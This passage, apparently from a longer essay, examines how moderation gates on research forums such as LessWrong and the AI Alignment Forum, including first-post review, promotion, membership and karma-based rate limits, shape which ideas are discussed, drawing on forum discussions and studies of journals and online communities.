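# How gatekeeping rules on small research forums shape which ideas get discussed

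## How forums decide who may post and what gets seen

A research forum is a website where people post arguments, results and questions about a field, and other users reply and vote. Most forums let anyone read, but they have rules, or gates, that limit who may post, how often, and which posts readers see. Some gates are obvious, such as a moderator's refusal of a first post, but most users don't notice others, such as the formula that orders the front page. When a field's researchers mostly read the same one or two sites, the gates on those sites help determine which ideas get discussed at all.

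### A newcomer's first post

Suppose someone who has never posted on LessWrong writes a critique of a well-known argument about AI risk and wants to publish it there. LessWrong is a forum founded in 2009 to improve human reasoning, and much of its discussion is now about artificial intelligence. Anyone can make an account, but other sites might already have stopped the critique. On the AI Alignment Forum, a linked site for research on making AI systems safe, invited members choose what appears. The paper repository arXiv asks newcomers to get an established author's endorsement before they submit in a subject area.

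The first real obstacle for newcomers to LessWrong is first-post review, in which a moderator reads their first post or comment before it becomes public. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* warns that the standard is particularly high for new users who write about AI and advises them to show that they know the existing arguments. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* also barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text.

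Once the moderator approves the critique, other users vote it up or down, and the running score, called karma, helps determine how many people see it. A strong vote counts as several ordinary ones, and usually counts for more when the voter has a lot of karma. Early votes may also influence later ones through herding, in which voters follow the votes they can already see instead of their own judgement.

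A post that few people see will get few replies, and this seems to affect whether a newcomer returns. *Why Do People Participate in Small Online Communities?* (Hwang and Foote, 2021) cites research on Yahoo! Groups which found that users who later became heavily engaged were far more likely to have had a quick response to their first post. This is a correlation. Better first posts probably attract quicker replies, and their writers might have stayed anyway. A rate limit, which caps how many posts or comments a user may publish in a given time, can also cut an exchange short, because a newcomer allowed only one comment a day can't hold much of a conversation.

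### Three kinds of gate, before or after publication

Gates on entry control whether a person or a first post gets in. Gates on visibility, which affect where an accepted post appears, include karma rankings and promotion, in which a member or moderator moves a post from LessWrong to the AI Alignment Forum. Gates on powers determine who may vote, whose votes weigh more and who may promote posts. In 2023, for instance, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced that LessWrong users would need a minimum karma, probably between 1 and 10, before they could vote. Such a rule doesn't reject any posts, but it determines whose preferences the ranking reflects, which over a few years could matter more than any single rejection.

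A forum can also choose whether to check posts before readers see them or let readers do the checking. LessWrong's moderators describe the tradeoff in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. If everything goes live, more people judge each post and the site depends less on a few moderators, but many users read a bad post before others vote it down, and it still turns up in search results. If moderators check posts first, they spare readers the bad ones, but the decision rests entirely on their own judgement, and they admit that they often disagree with each other. Checking first can also hold up a newcomer's comment until the discussion is over, as the LessWrong moderator Ruby pointed out in *LW moderation: my current thoughts and questions* (2023).

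It is unclear whether newcomers should prefer to be rejected outright or to be allowed to post and risk downvotes and criticism. One new user, whose first posts had drawn both, told Ruby that a clear rejection would have been better than "a death by a thousand cuts".

### What gates protect and what they lose

The main argument for gates is that reading and moderating take time. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader of that forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, complained of 15 to 20 posts a day, many of them machine-written. The reader said that the titles alone made them want to leave, and that genuine newcomers were being overlooked. Experts can go elsewhere if a venue is noisy, and if they leave, others lose their reason to come. The Reddit users whom Hwang and Foote interviewed valued small communities partly for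 their expertise and trust. In *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 8,767 Facebook groups that began to require a leader's approval for every post, and matched most of them with similar groups that did not. Within four weeks, the average post drew 13.4 comments, up from 7.6, and the share of posts that members reported as objectionable fell from 0.75% to 0.10%. However, total comments also fell, from about 402 a day to 233.

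But gates can also cause three kinds of loss. A wrongful rejection is a good contribution that a gate keeps out. A deterred contribution is one that its author never submits because of the gate. A gate can also produce groupthink, which is agreement that persists because a forum discourages or filters out dissent without answering it. This risk is greatest when people judge criticism of themselves. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, LessWrong's moderators concede "obvious hazards of groupthink" in rejecting criticism, but add that much criticism repeats points the site has already discussed at length. Both can be true, but an outsider has trouble telling a stale objection from an unwelcome one, and a moderator with thirty posts to review may not do much better.

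Journals give some idea of how often gatekeepers make mistakes, because a rejected paper usually appears elsewhere and collects citations there. Kyle Siler and colleagues traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rejected manuscripts were published elsewhere. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the accepted papers were cited more on average, so the editors evidently had some ability to judge which papers would be cited. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to a reviewer. A digest from the European Association of Science Editors, EASE's *B – Peer review effectiveness* (2016), concludes that methods which raise average quality may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

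Citations are a crude measure, and some of those papers may have improved between rejection and publication. Results also differ between journals. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that editors were better at telling high-impact manuscripts apart before peer review than editors and reviewers together were afterward. This is some evidence against the idea that the best work is lost in quick screening.

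### Why a flood of weak posts leads to stricter gates

An invented example shows how the volume of submissions affects what readers see. A forum receives 100 submissions in a month, of which 10 are good. Its moderators accept 80% of the good posts and 10% of the rest, so readers see 8 good posts and 9 weak ones, and miss 2 good ones. Submissions then rise to 1,000 a month, and all the growth is in weak posts. The moderators accept the same percentages as before, so readers now see 8 good posts and 99 weak ones. The chance that a randomly chosen post is good falls from almost one in two to about one in thirteen.

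If moderators cannot get better at telling good posts from weak ones, they can only raise the bar. How many more good posts they then reject depends on how similar good and weak posts look at a glance. A common simplification is to assume that moderators' impressions of each group follow a bell curve, with equal spread and a higher average for the good posts. If 80% of good posts and 10% of weak posts pass, the two averages are about 2.1 standard deviations apart, and this gap can be used to calculate both pass rates at any other bar.

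| Submissions and bar | Good posts passed | Weak posts passed | Good share of what readers see | Good posts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, original bar | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 47% | 2 |
| 1,000, original bar | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7% | 2 |
| 1,000, bar that passes 1% of weak posts | about 4 of 10 | about 10 of 990 | 30% | 6 |
| 1,000, bar that restores the old mix | about 3 of 10 | about 3 of 990 | 47% | 7 |

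Restoring the mix readers were used to therefore means rejecting seven good posts instead of two. The example is harsh because it assumes that good submissions don't grow at all. If they had also grown tenfold, the mix would have stayed the same and only the workload would have risen. Ruby feared something closer to the harsh version, reasoning that people who found LessWrong while it was obscure were more likely to suit it than people who came because AI was in the news. Ruby treated moderation as the same tradeoff between two errors, and concluded that with ten times as many new users the site might have to risk rejecting many good posts.

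Moderators might escape the trade-off by judging better if they had more time per post, but a flood of posts leaves them less. Even trained editors are inconsistent when they work quickly. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports only modest agreement when several editors of one journal screened the same submissions. Journals face the same limit in two models of publishing in the age of AI-written papers. In the simulation *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), the number of papers journals can accept does not grow, and rising submissions produce backlogs and extreme rates of rejection without review. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) assumes that software instantly screens out some flawed papers. The rest still wait for human attention, and the delay grows more and more steeply as submissions approach the number people can handle.

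Actual communities do tighten their rules under pressure. The Facebook groups that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied tended to turn on post approval after weeks of rising activity, often right after a spike in reported or deleted posts. NoSleep, a Reddit community for horror stories, had about 240,000 subscribers in May 2014, when Reddit began subscribing every new user to it automatically, and its subscriber count doubled in less than a month. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed twelve participants, who credited its survival to strict moderators, members who voted down rule-breaking comments, and software that, among other things, limited each user to one story a day. The participants also said that a new rule against supernatural stories annoyed established writers who could have handled them well, and one writer said he now contributed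 less. Only one of the twelve described himself as a former member, so the interviews may understate the drawbacks of these restrictions.

### What a log of rejected posts leaves out

LessWrong's *Moderation Log* lists rejected posts, usually with a reason, so anyone can search it for good work that the moderators misjudged. This is about as much openness about wrongful rejections as one could ask of a forum. However, the log can't include posts that people were deterred from submitting.

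Ni, Basson and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 5,000 researchers for *Gender differences in submission behavior exacerbate publication disparities in elite journals* and found that 48.7% of men but only 37.0% of women had ever submitted a paper to *Science*, *Nature* or *PNAS*. Women were also more likely to say that others had advised them not to submit. Among those who did submit, men and women reported no significant difference in acceptance or in rejection without review, so an audit of the journals' decisions alone would miss the disparity in submissions.

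Unusually, the Facebook study counted submissions as well as published posts. Published posts fell from roughly 80 a day to 30. Leaders approved a steady 63% or so of submissions, but submissions fell from 76 a day to 58 over four weeks. A rejection queue would not show that decline, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could not say whether the missing posts were mostly bad or whether newcomers held back more than veterans did. People may also hold back without a rule. In reply to the EA Forum complaint about machine-written posts, a member of about six years said the popularity of such views had already deterred them from posting some of their ideas. Logs of rejected posts may also affect what people submit. The newcomer who wrote *A letter to the Editor* to LessWrong had first read through its rejected posts to learn what was unacceptable, which could help someone improve a first post or discourage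 them from submitting it.

Counting deterred contributions requires estimating what people would have sent without the gate. Comparing gated forums with open ones is unreliable because forums often adopt gates when they are already in trouble. Matching similar groups, as the Facebook study did, helps only with the differences that researchers can measure. A natural experiment uses a sudden rule change, instead of random assignment by researchers, to estimate an effect. In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give the example of Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, introduced in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland before and after the change with those in England, which had no such policy.

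*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) examines 136 wikis, websites that their readers can edit, that began requiring an account. It compares editing on each wiki just before and just after the change, allowing for existing trends. An abrupt drop at that point is hard to attribute to anything but the rule, and it includes edits that people never made. Most of the lost edits were ones that other editors would have left in place. The method captures only the immediate effect, and only on communities whose administrators wanted the change or agreed to it.

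Four questions apply to any gate. The first is what happens to newcomers, including those who never try. The second is whether the quality of ideas rises, and whether the best work survives along with the average. The third is whether a well-argued objection to the prevailing view can get in, and whether anyone sees it. The fourth is how long good work waits before it reaches the people who could use it.

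## The AI Alignment Forum: invited members choose what appears

The AI Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site that was even harder for outsiders to enter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of safe AI, opened the earlier site to new contributors in March 2015. According to *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), many of its early users came from a closed email group on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. MIRI wanted to keep that level of mathematical discussion on a site that anyone could read and new people could find and join.

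### The two-Like rule of 2015

Outsiders could not write posts on this forum. They could log in through Facebook, which the administrators required to reduce spam, and submit a title and a link to work on another site, such as a personal blog. At first only full members and the submitter could see the link. After one member Liked it, members could reply, and after a second Like everyone could see it. Outsiders' comments also needed two Likes. People who linked to good original work of their own could get permission to post, comment and Like. The founders of MathOverflow, a mathematics site that also gives users more powers in stages, had advised on the design.

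Two Likes was a low bar only if members regularly looked through the hidden links. Otherwise, a good link could stay hidden indefinitely without anyone having judged it.

The forum also restricted subject matter. *Welcome, new contributors!* lists decision theory, reasoning about mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out, and corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it, as on-topic. Existential risks and "non-technical philosophizing" were off-topic, as were general advances in machine learning that didn't apply directly to one of the on-topic subjects. Moderators could close discussions that strayed. Someone who studied the safety of actual neural networks would have had little to post there.

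By 2018 these limits had become a problem. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) gives three reasons for replacing the old site. It was hard to maintain, it was hard to bring new researchers into, and agent foundations was only one approach to alignment when people with different approaches needed to talk to each other. LessWrong's developers built the new forum on LessWrong's software. They announced a beta on 10 July and launched the forum on 29 October, according to the EA Forum wiki's entry *AI Alignment Forum*.

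In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka (2018), described helping new people start technical alignment research as one of the forum's core goals. To serve established researchers as well, the design would give them a space of their own, while everyone else would read and comment on the same posts on LessWrong. During the beta, one LessWrong user complained about "explicit status stratification", since only people the moderators approved would get the forum's special marks and votes, and asked the developers to at least "hide our lack of worth from us".

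### How a post gets in today

The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share accounts and a database. A member's post goes up on the Alignment Forum at once, without review, and a copy appears on LessWrong, where people who aren't members can comment. The Alignment Forum shows only those LessWrong comments that members wrote or that someone has promoted.

*Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), which sets out the forum's rules, gives non-members two ways in. They can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the post. Since August 2021 they can also submit directly to the Alignment Forum, in which case two things happen:

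1. The submission appears on LessWrong straight away, though a newcomer presumably has to pass LessWrong's own first-post review. People can read it and reply, and the author can edit it.
2. It also enters a review queue. The administrators promise to accept or reject it within three days, and to give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject it.

The administrators consider how a post is received on LessWrong. They will probably accept a post that several members are already discussing there. A post they reject stays on LessWrong.

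| | 2015 forum | Alignment Forum, 2018 to mid-2021 | Alignment Forum since August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a non-member can do | Submit a link or a comment | Post or comment on LessWrong | The same, or submit directly |
| Who can see it in the meantime | Members and the submitter | Everyone, on LessWrong | Everyone, on LessWrong |
| How it gets in | Two Likes from members | Promotion | Promotion, or an administrator accepts it |
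| Promised answer | None | None | Within three days, with a reason for any refusal |

A non-member whose post is accepted can respond directly to all the comments on it, but only members can comment freely elsewhere on the forum and promote other people's work. Habryka said at the launch that the software would recommend people to the moderators as candidates for membership if members often promoted their work and gave it a lot of karma. *Welcome & FAQ!* says "Maybe but not definitely!" to people who work on alignment professionally and expect to be members, and adds that an invitation is likely only after several members are excited to see a person's work.

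The Alignment Forum also has its own karma score. LessWrong displays a main score for each post, which combines votes from both sites, and a smaller one for the Alignment Forum alone. The Alignment Forum displays only its own. At the launch, anyone whose work had been promoted even once could vote toward this second score, so the group of voters was somewhat larger than the membership, but it was still small and the members had in effect chosen it. A critique that impressed LessWrong's users but not alignment researchers could therefore score well on LessWrong and poorly on the Alignment Forum, if it appeared there at all.

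LessWrong's team runs the forum day to day. An independent board of representatives from major alignment organizations and some independent members oversees major decisions. The FAQ doesn't name the board's members or list the decisions referred to it, so it is hard to tell whether the board restrains the administrators much.

According to the FAQ, the forum has about 50 to 100 members and will not grow quickly. That count is probably out of date, since the forum's founders gave the same range at the launch in 2018 and it was still in the FAQ in 2021 and in August 2026. Readers also commented that the page's reading list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and an administrator agreed that it needed updating. The forum was still publishing new posts in 2026, but there seems to be no newer published membership figure.

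### Three applications and no reply

The best-documented case of someone applying for membership is that of Peter Hase, an interpretability researcher who was partway through a PhD. Hase (2021), in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, described applying twice through the website in 2020. He received no reply to the first application, so he added details about his research to the second, but received no reply to that either.

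Hase was then writing a long review of interpretability research with Owen Shen, who was already a member. The review included summaries of 70 papers. In December Shen contacted a moderator on Hase's behalf. The moderator suggested they post the review on LessWrong and let the moderators promote it. They declined because they could publish it from Shen's account. Hase also had an academic audience and didn't want the review to appear only on LessWrong, which he thought most newcomers would take for a forum about rationality.

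Hase applied a third time before the review came out in April 2021, explaining that he was working with a member, and again got no reply. Shen asked once more a week before publication. Hase learned only then that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators noticed them. A moderator offered to list him as a co-author and to promote any comments he made on LessWrong. But when the review went up on the Alignment Forum, Hase could not reply there to comments on his own work, so Shen had to handle the comments and corrections.

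A week or two later Shen asked whether the review had changed anything, and it hadn't. Nobody on the team was responsible for promoting people to membership, and this moderator didn't want to decide alone. The moderator offered to message the team, but soon wrote back that they would be too busy to look into it for a few weeks and suggested trying another moderator. Hase concluded that the forum had been closed to the public for at least six months, and that someone without a friend on the inside would not have learned even that. An earlier LessWrong question, *How does one get invited to the alignment forum?*, complained that the application form gave very little detail about what work the moderators expected. It did not object to moderators using their judgement, but suggested that more detail would encourage people to work toward the standard.

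Some of what happened to Hase was accidental. Habryka, who replied for the administrators, apologized and explained that the software let a post's main author answer comments, but not its co-authors. He promised to fix this. The moderator Shen had contacted over Facebook Messenger had apparently treated the requests as a chat among friends. The team usually answered messages within a day if people used the site's chat button, but Hase had never realized what the button was for, and Shen had switched it off years before.

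However, the administrators deliberately left applications unanswered, keeping them as information for occasional rounds of invitations. The form did warn that they accepted very few new members, but Habryka granted that they should have told applicants more clearly not to expect a quick reply.

### The argument that experts need a closed venue

Habryka also defended the forum's limits on membership, giving the fullest explanation of why a research forum might want to keep most people out.

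It starts from what researchers told the founders when they were planning the forum. There was "almost universal consensus", he wrote, that researchers would not take part in an open forum, because discussion on almost every open forum is poor. They valued the site almost entirely because it was closed. They could assume that whatever they saw there was worth reading, and send a colleague a link without worrying about what else was on the page.

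A forum also needs enough people to keep going. According to Habryka, earlier attempts at alignment forums had usually failed to attract them because it is very hard to get people to check several sites. Many of the researchers he most wanted were already reading LessWrong. The founders tied the new forum to it, which let those researchers take part without forming a new habit. Habryka doubted that a separate site would ever have attracted enough people.

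Any member can promote anyone's work, so Habryka compared members to curators, journal editors or conference committees, and noted that most people with posts on the forum were not members. Few people would expect to join a journal's editorial board by filling in a form, but outsiders do need a way to get their work considered. He thought LessWrong offered an easier one than journals do, because anyone could post there and get replies the same day. If nobody had promoted a post after a day, the author could message the administrators and get an answer within 24 hours. Only one or two people a month did this, and he said he could handle ten times as many.

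Habryka had considered two more conventional arrangements and thought both were worse. One was trial membership. People hate losing something they have had, and almost everyone the founders consulted expected those who failed a trial to be disappointed or angry. Habryka recalled feeling that way after internships, even when he had known from the start that a job offer was very unlikely. The other was a queue in which moderators see a post before anyone else does. An author might spend dozens of hours on a post before learning whether anyone would read it. Habryka also estimated that giving feedback on every post would take two or three people working full time.

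The claim about what researchers wanted rests on Habryka's report of conversations. He didn't say how many people the founders had talked to, and they probably talked to the people they hoped to invite, who stood to gain most and lose least from a closed forum. The claim is still plausible, because busy people do leave noisy sites, as the daily reader of the EA Forum was threatening to do. A survey of people invited to the beta gives some support for tying the forum to LessWrong. Respondents rated whether the link would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The 34 answers averaged 3.7, and only one was below 3. But the survey doesn't show whether the same people would have stayed away from an open forum.

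By August 2021 the forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day since its launch. The 34 people who answered the beta survey had predicted about one post and three comments a day between them. The comparison is loose, since the totals probably include older posts that the administrators imported, and many more people than those 34 contributed. Still, the figures show that a closed forum with an open twin can attract enough people to survive. The history of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum doesn't show whether an open forum would have failed, because that forum was gated too, and the people who replaced it thought it too narrow and too hard to join.

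Someone who helped design the Alignment Forum was less sure than Habryka about what would happen if it opened up. In the discussion under Hase's post, this designer expected many more bad posts and comments, but admitted that this could be wrong, since LessWrong's comments were "pretty good". The designer argued more strongly that opening a forum is harder to undo than keeping it closed. If quality slowly declines after a forum opens, administrators have to take access away from people who have grown used to it, whereas they can open a closed forum whenever they like. This is a good reason for caution at the start, but it gets weaker with time, because administrators who keep putting off opening never find out whether the forum needed to be closed.

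### What Hase answered

Hase accepted that the forum should have a bar, even a very high one, but he objected to the procedure. In Hase's view, Habryka was using "closed" to mean that little gets through, while Hase meant that an outsider has no way to apply. Journals are open in Hase's sense, since anyone may submit a paper and will get a decision. He had found it easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference than to get his review onto the Alignment Forum.

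Posting on LessWrong did not solve this for Hase, because it was "a waiting-and-hoping game". An author didn't know whether any member had looked at a post, what the members were looking for, or what to do if they passed it over. He suggested that the administrators publish acceptance rates or examples of track records that had been good enough. Membership depended so heavily on trust, he warned, that the forum could otherwise look like an "old boys' club". He also worried about how this would look to AI researchers outside the field, many of whom already thought its concerns were fringe. He had not known that members were curators, and he thought the website should say so plainly.

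Hase then asked whether his own record met the bar. Habryka said the team had considered it and it didn't. He called the review with Shen "great", but said they would want more highly relevant papers or really strong references. He conceded that the moderators might have "a particular blindspot around transparency work", meaning interpretability. He had not looked much into its literature, partly because such work could appear in ordinary computer science journals, where he didn't see it. He had recently come to think that interpretability mattered more, and said he might later "feel really silly" for having thought Hase fell short.

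This seems to me the most important part of the exchange for anyone interested in how gates affect ideas.

The 2015 forum's written rules excluded most machine learning. The new forum dropped that restriction, and the people it invited said they wanted machine learning too. In the beta survey, they rated new safety research of the kind done at OpenAI and DeepMind 4.2 out of 5, just below theoretical work at 4.4. But an interpretability researcher could still fall short because the few people who judged him didn't follow his subject, even if nobody was hostile to it.

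Others in the discussion, including some who used the forum, were also confused about the rules. One member had not known that comments regularly moved over from LessWrong. Another had assumed that only members could submit posts. People who were not logged in saw a comment box with a submit button, but if they wrote a comment and then logged in with a non-member account, the box and their text disappeared. When someone objected that a pinned FAQ explained everything, others replied that most people don't read manuals, and that someone who has the wrong idea of how a site works won't know to check the FAQ.

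Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, suggested dropping the word "closed". He thought the forum had made alignment research much easier for the public to read than academic research. After seeing the explanations, he also thought the forum was easier to write for than academic venues, but he didn't expect academics to agree.

### The queue of August 2021

Earlier in the discussion, Habryka had argued that submission queues have "reliable failure modes", such as authors getting angry when they are rejected with little or no explanation. Hase disagreed on that point and thought one sentence would anger authors less than silence, as long as the site told them to expect only one sentence.

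Habryka then sketched the system that the forum adopted by August. He still wanted writers to get some benefit early on, the part of the old arrangement he cared about most, so every submission would appear on LessWrong immediately, whatever the administrators decided. The new system added the review and the one-sentence reason. He thought the team could handle the work but said he would undo the change if it couldn't. When someone proposed letting members share the reviewing, he preferred that the administrators do it alone for a few months first to learn what problems came up.

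The queue dealt with much of what Hase had complained about. An outsider can now ask for a decision and get one without knowing anybody. The queue did less about membership. The FAQ still gives no acceptance rate and no examples of a sufficient record. The link with LessWrong also remains, so an academic who doesn't want to publish there has gained little. There seem to be no public figures on how many submissions the queue has received, how many the administrators accepted, or how often they met the three-day deadline.

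Not everyone had heard about the queue. In 2023, when it was more than a year old, a LessWrong user frustrated that decent posts about AI were getting lost on that site complained of not being "even allowed to post on alignmentforum!" In the same discussion, an administrator said the team might rename the forum, start a broader one, or shut it down and let someone else fill the gap.

### How many good posts does the gate miss?

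The Alignment Forum accepts that it will miss some good work. *Welcome & FAQ!* includes a description of the forum as a place where researchers can trust that everything will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives", or wrongful rejections. This trade-off is reasonable if the wrongful rejections are few and do little harm, and if accepting them does improve quality.

Non-members' work also appears on the forum. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed, although the forum had at most about 100 members. If "several hundred" means 300, at least two-thirds of the contributors were not members, which fits Habryka's remark that most people with posts weren't. Some of them may have contributed only a comment, or a post that the administrators imported from an older site. Members probably post more often, so non-members' share of posts could be much smaller than their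 share of contributors. No published figure for their share of posts seems to exist, for either recent or older posts.

Overlooking a good post does less harm than it would at a journal, because the post is still on LessWrong, but fewer researchers may find it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, covered every arXiv paper on alignment and all Alignment Forum posts, with no such guarantee for posts that appeared only on LessWrong. Surveys like this one help new researchers decide what to read and work on.

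It is more doubtful that missing good posts helps keep the forum's quality high. At one time only eight people could move a non-member's post to the forum, and other members could only suggest one. After the eight had promoted a LessWrong user's post on decision theory but left three others that the user considered more relevant, the user asked whether all the moderators had read those three and decided against them, or whether nobody had looked. The answer was that probably nobody had looked, and one of the eight admitted to promoting posts "pretty haphazardly". In the 2021 discussion a member said they had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, and Habryka confirmed that a few members did almost all of the promoting. If a good post stays out because nobody read it, readers gain nothing, and a stricter or looser standard would make no difference. The queue should have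 reduced this problem, at least for authors who know about the queue.

The good posts that the forum misses are also unlikely to be a random sample. Habryka's blind spot suggests that more of them are on subjects the gatekeepers don't follow, and perhaps use approaches they don't find promising. This could narrow the range of ideas discussed, whereas random misses would only reduce the number of posts. Members join when existing members are excited by their work, and then help decide what else appears, so a preference could persist for years without anyone intending it. However, the founders set out to bring together people from rival approaches, and the members disagree about many things.

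Whether an outsider's critique appears on the Alignment Forum may depend on whether a member wants to answer it. When a member replied on the forum to a comment that was only on LessWrong, the software automatically promoted the comment, and one administrator thought most outsiders' comments got there this way. The rule is sensible, since a reply is hard to understand without the comment it answers. Members can reasonably ignore a weak objection, but they might also ignore a strong one because it is awkward to answer. There is no evidence on how often that happens.

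Members' work appears immediately, while outsiders' work takes longer. In 2021 Habryka said that relevant, high-quality comments were usually moved to the forum within a day, and people with work in the queue are now promised a decision within three days. That wait hardly matters for a long research post, but it may matter for a comment, because members could have stopped discussing the post by the time the comment appears.

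A researcher could measure a good part of this because the posts and comments that the Alignment Forum passes over remain public on LessWrong, alongside those it accepts. Most forums delete or hide what they reject. The researcher could sample both groups, remove the names and scores, and ask specialists from several subfields which items belong on the forum. The results would provide an estimate of wrongful rejections and show whether they cluster in particular subjects. The estimate would not count people like Hase, who declined to post his review on LessWrong and could post it on the Alignment Forum only because his co-author was a member.

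## LessWrong: first-post review, karma limits and bans

Outsiders who want their work on the Alignment Forum usually have to publish it on LessWrong too, so LessWrong's gatekeeping affects both sites. Before 2023, LessWrong's moderators often approved a newcomer's weak post, perhaps downvoting it themselves, and let voters judge it. They now reject many first posts, and software limits how often users can post if their later writing scores badly. In August 2025, the head administrator banned one of the site's best-known critics for three years, and users were still arguing about the ban in May 2026.

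### The tightening of April 2023

In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the moderators explained that they were tightening the rules because many new members wanted to discuss AI but had no particular attachment to the site's standards of argument. They had noticed this for a few years, but it had become much more pronounced in recent months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had just called for AI development to be shut down in a *TIME* article, which brought a lot of new people to the site.

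The moderators announced a karma minimum for voting and said new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. The minimum presumably kept a wave of newcomers from deciding what got rewarded before they knew the site well.

The moderators compared LessWrong to a university, which can teach beginners only because it doesn't admit everyone. One moderator told newcomers to treat a first post as an admissions essay and to explain its main point and intended readers in about three sentences. Fiction and long manifestos were likely to fail, partly because a moderator with many posts to read can't evaluate them quickly. The same moderator advised people whose posts on AI fell short to do about 16 hours of background reading and spend 4 hours thinking about one narrow question. The moderator was happy to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't spend those 20 hours.

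This standard applied to both sides of the argument about AI risk. The moderator was tired of newcomers who called the site's users doomsday cultists, and also of a batch of posts arguing that alignment was doomed, though the moderator didn't strongly disagree with that view. Still, the standard is probably harder for dissenters to meet. A newcomer who accepts the usual view can build on it after reading a few introductions, while one who thinks it is mistaken has to find and answer the standard replies. That person may not want to spend 20 hours on a framework that looks wrong from the start.

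In a draft explanation for rejected users, the moderators invited disagreement and advised critics to address the reasons people hold a common position as well as the position itself. One reader wanted the moderators to go further and tell newcomers plainly that they could challenge the site's basic assumptions, as long as they weren't repeating an objection that others had already spent hundreds of hours answering.

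### The page of rejected posts

Ruby announced the public page of rejected posts and comments in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. When moderators reject something, they tick one or more standard reasons, each of which sends the author a longer explanation, and they often add their own comments. An author who disagrees can message them, raise it in a monthly open thread or write a post about it. Ruby argued that newcomers should now be less afraid of posting, because the worst outcome was quick feedback from a moderator instead of downvotes from many strangers. But the rejection is public, which some people might find just as unpleasant.

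Some of the standard reasons for rejection are hard to object to, such as gratuitous offensiveness or an introduction that never gets to the point. Posts can also be rejected for failing to address earlier discussion that LessWrong's readers know, or for missing "rationality basics", such as putting numbers on one's uncertainty. These two reasons could exclude good dissent. An economist or philosopher with a sound objection might fail on both counts simply because they learned to argue somewhere else.

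An early reader of the page found an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and an account of hearing voices at night. The reader was less sure about the beginners' questions and mediocre AI stories, which would have been fine once a month but not every day. One moderator thought fiction was too hard to judge from the first few paragraphs and wanted newcomers to post something more concrete first, while Ruby, another moderator, was more open to it. A good story might be rejected only because it takes too long to read.

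Nobody seems to have published a systematic audit of the page. Zack M. Davis, who has used LessWrong since before its official founding and is one of the moderators' harshest critics, accepts first-post review. In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), he says that no established users write manifestos against censoring the rejected posts, because they agree that it keeps the site readable. Their agreement is some evidence in favor of the review, but they are not the users whose first posts get rejected.

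### Automatic rate limits

Once newcomers pass review, their karma determines how often they can write. The moderator Raymond Arnold designed this system and explained it in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023). Moderators were spending about 20 minutes a day on content from new or downvoted users, and Arnold found it emotionally exhausting to keep deciding when to step in. The rush of newcomers in April 2023 made automation more urgent.

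The software uses four numbers:

- **Total karma** is the net score from every vote the user has ever received.
- **Recent karma** is the net score of the user's last 20 posts and comments, without the user's own votes.
- **Last month's karma** counts only those of the 20 that the user published in the past 30 days.
- **The downvoter count** is the number of different people who have downvoted the user's recent work.

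Arnold included the last of these so that one angry person or a small clique couldn't silence someone. These were the main limits on January 25, 2025:

| Condition | Downvoters needed | Comments allowed | Posts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | No minimum | 3 a day | 2 a week |
| Total karma −1 or lower | No minimum | 1 a day | 1 a fortnight |
| Recent karma 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | No minimum | 3 a day | No extra limit |
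| Recent karma −1 or lower | 3 | 1 an hour | No extra limit |
| Recent karma −5 or lower | 4 | 1 a day | No extra limit |
| Recent karma −15 or lower | 4 | 1 every three days, if total is 500 or less | 1 a week |
| Recent karma −30 or lower, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 a week, if last month's karma is also −30 or lower | 1 a fortnight |
| Recent karma −45 or lower, total −1 or lower | 5 | As above | 1 every three weeks |
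| Recent karma −60 or lower, total −1 or lower | 5 | As above | 1 every four weeks |

A single post can also trigger a limit. If its karma falls to −15 with four downvoters, its author can publish only one post a week. At −45 with five downvoters, the limit is one post every three weeks. Most of the escalating comment limits don't apply under a user's own posts, so a limited user can still answer readers there. The hourly limit applies there too, because Arnold thought people might need to slow down in a heated argument wherever it happened.

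Arnold later added a note that the escalating limits now applied only to users with negative total karma. But the published list attaches that condition only to the strictest limits, and established users have complained of hitting the milder ones. Users therefore cannot easily tell from the explanation exactly which rules apply to them.

The numbers may also have changed since January 2025. About a year later, a user who couldn't see why they had been limited pointed out that the explanation was out of date. The user then found the rule on LessWrong's moderation page, which shows the current limits. It restricted people to three comments a day unless their last 20 items had a net score of at least 2, as in the third row of the table. LessWrong doesn't seem to have announced different numbers.

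### One user's path through the limits

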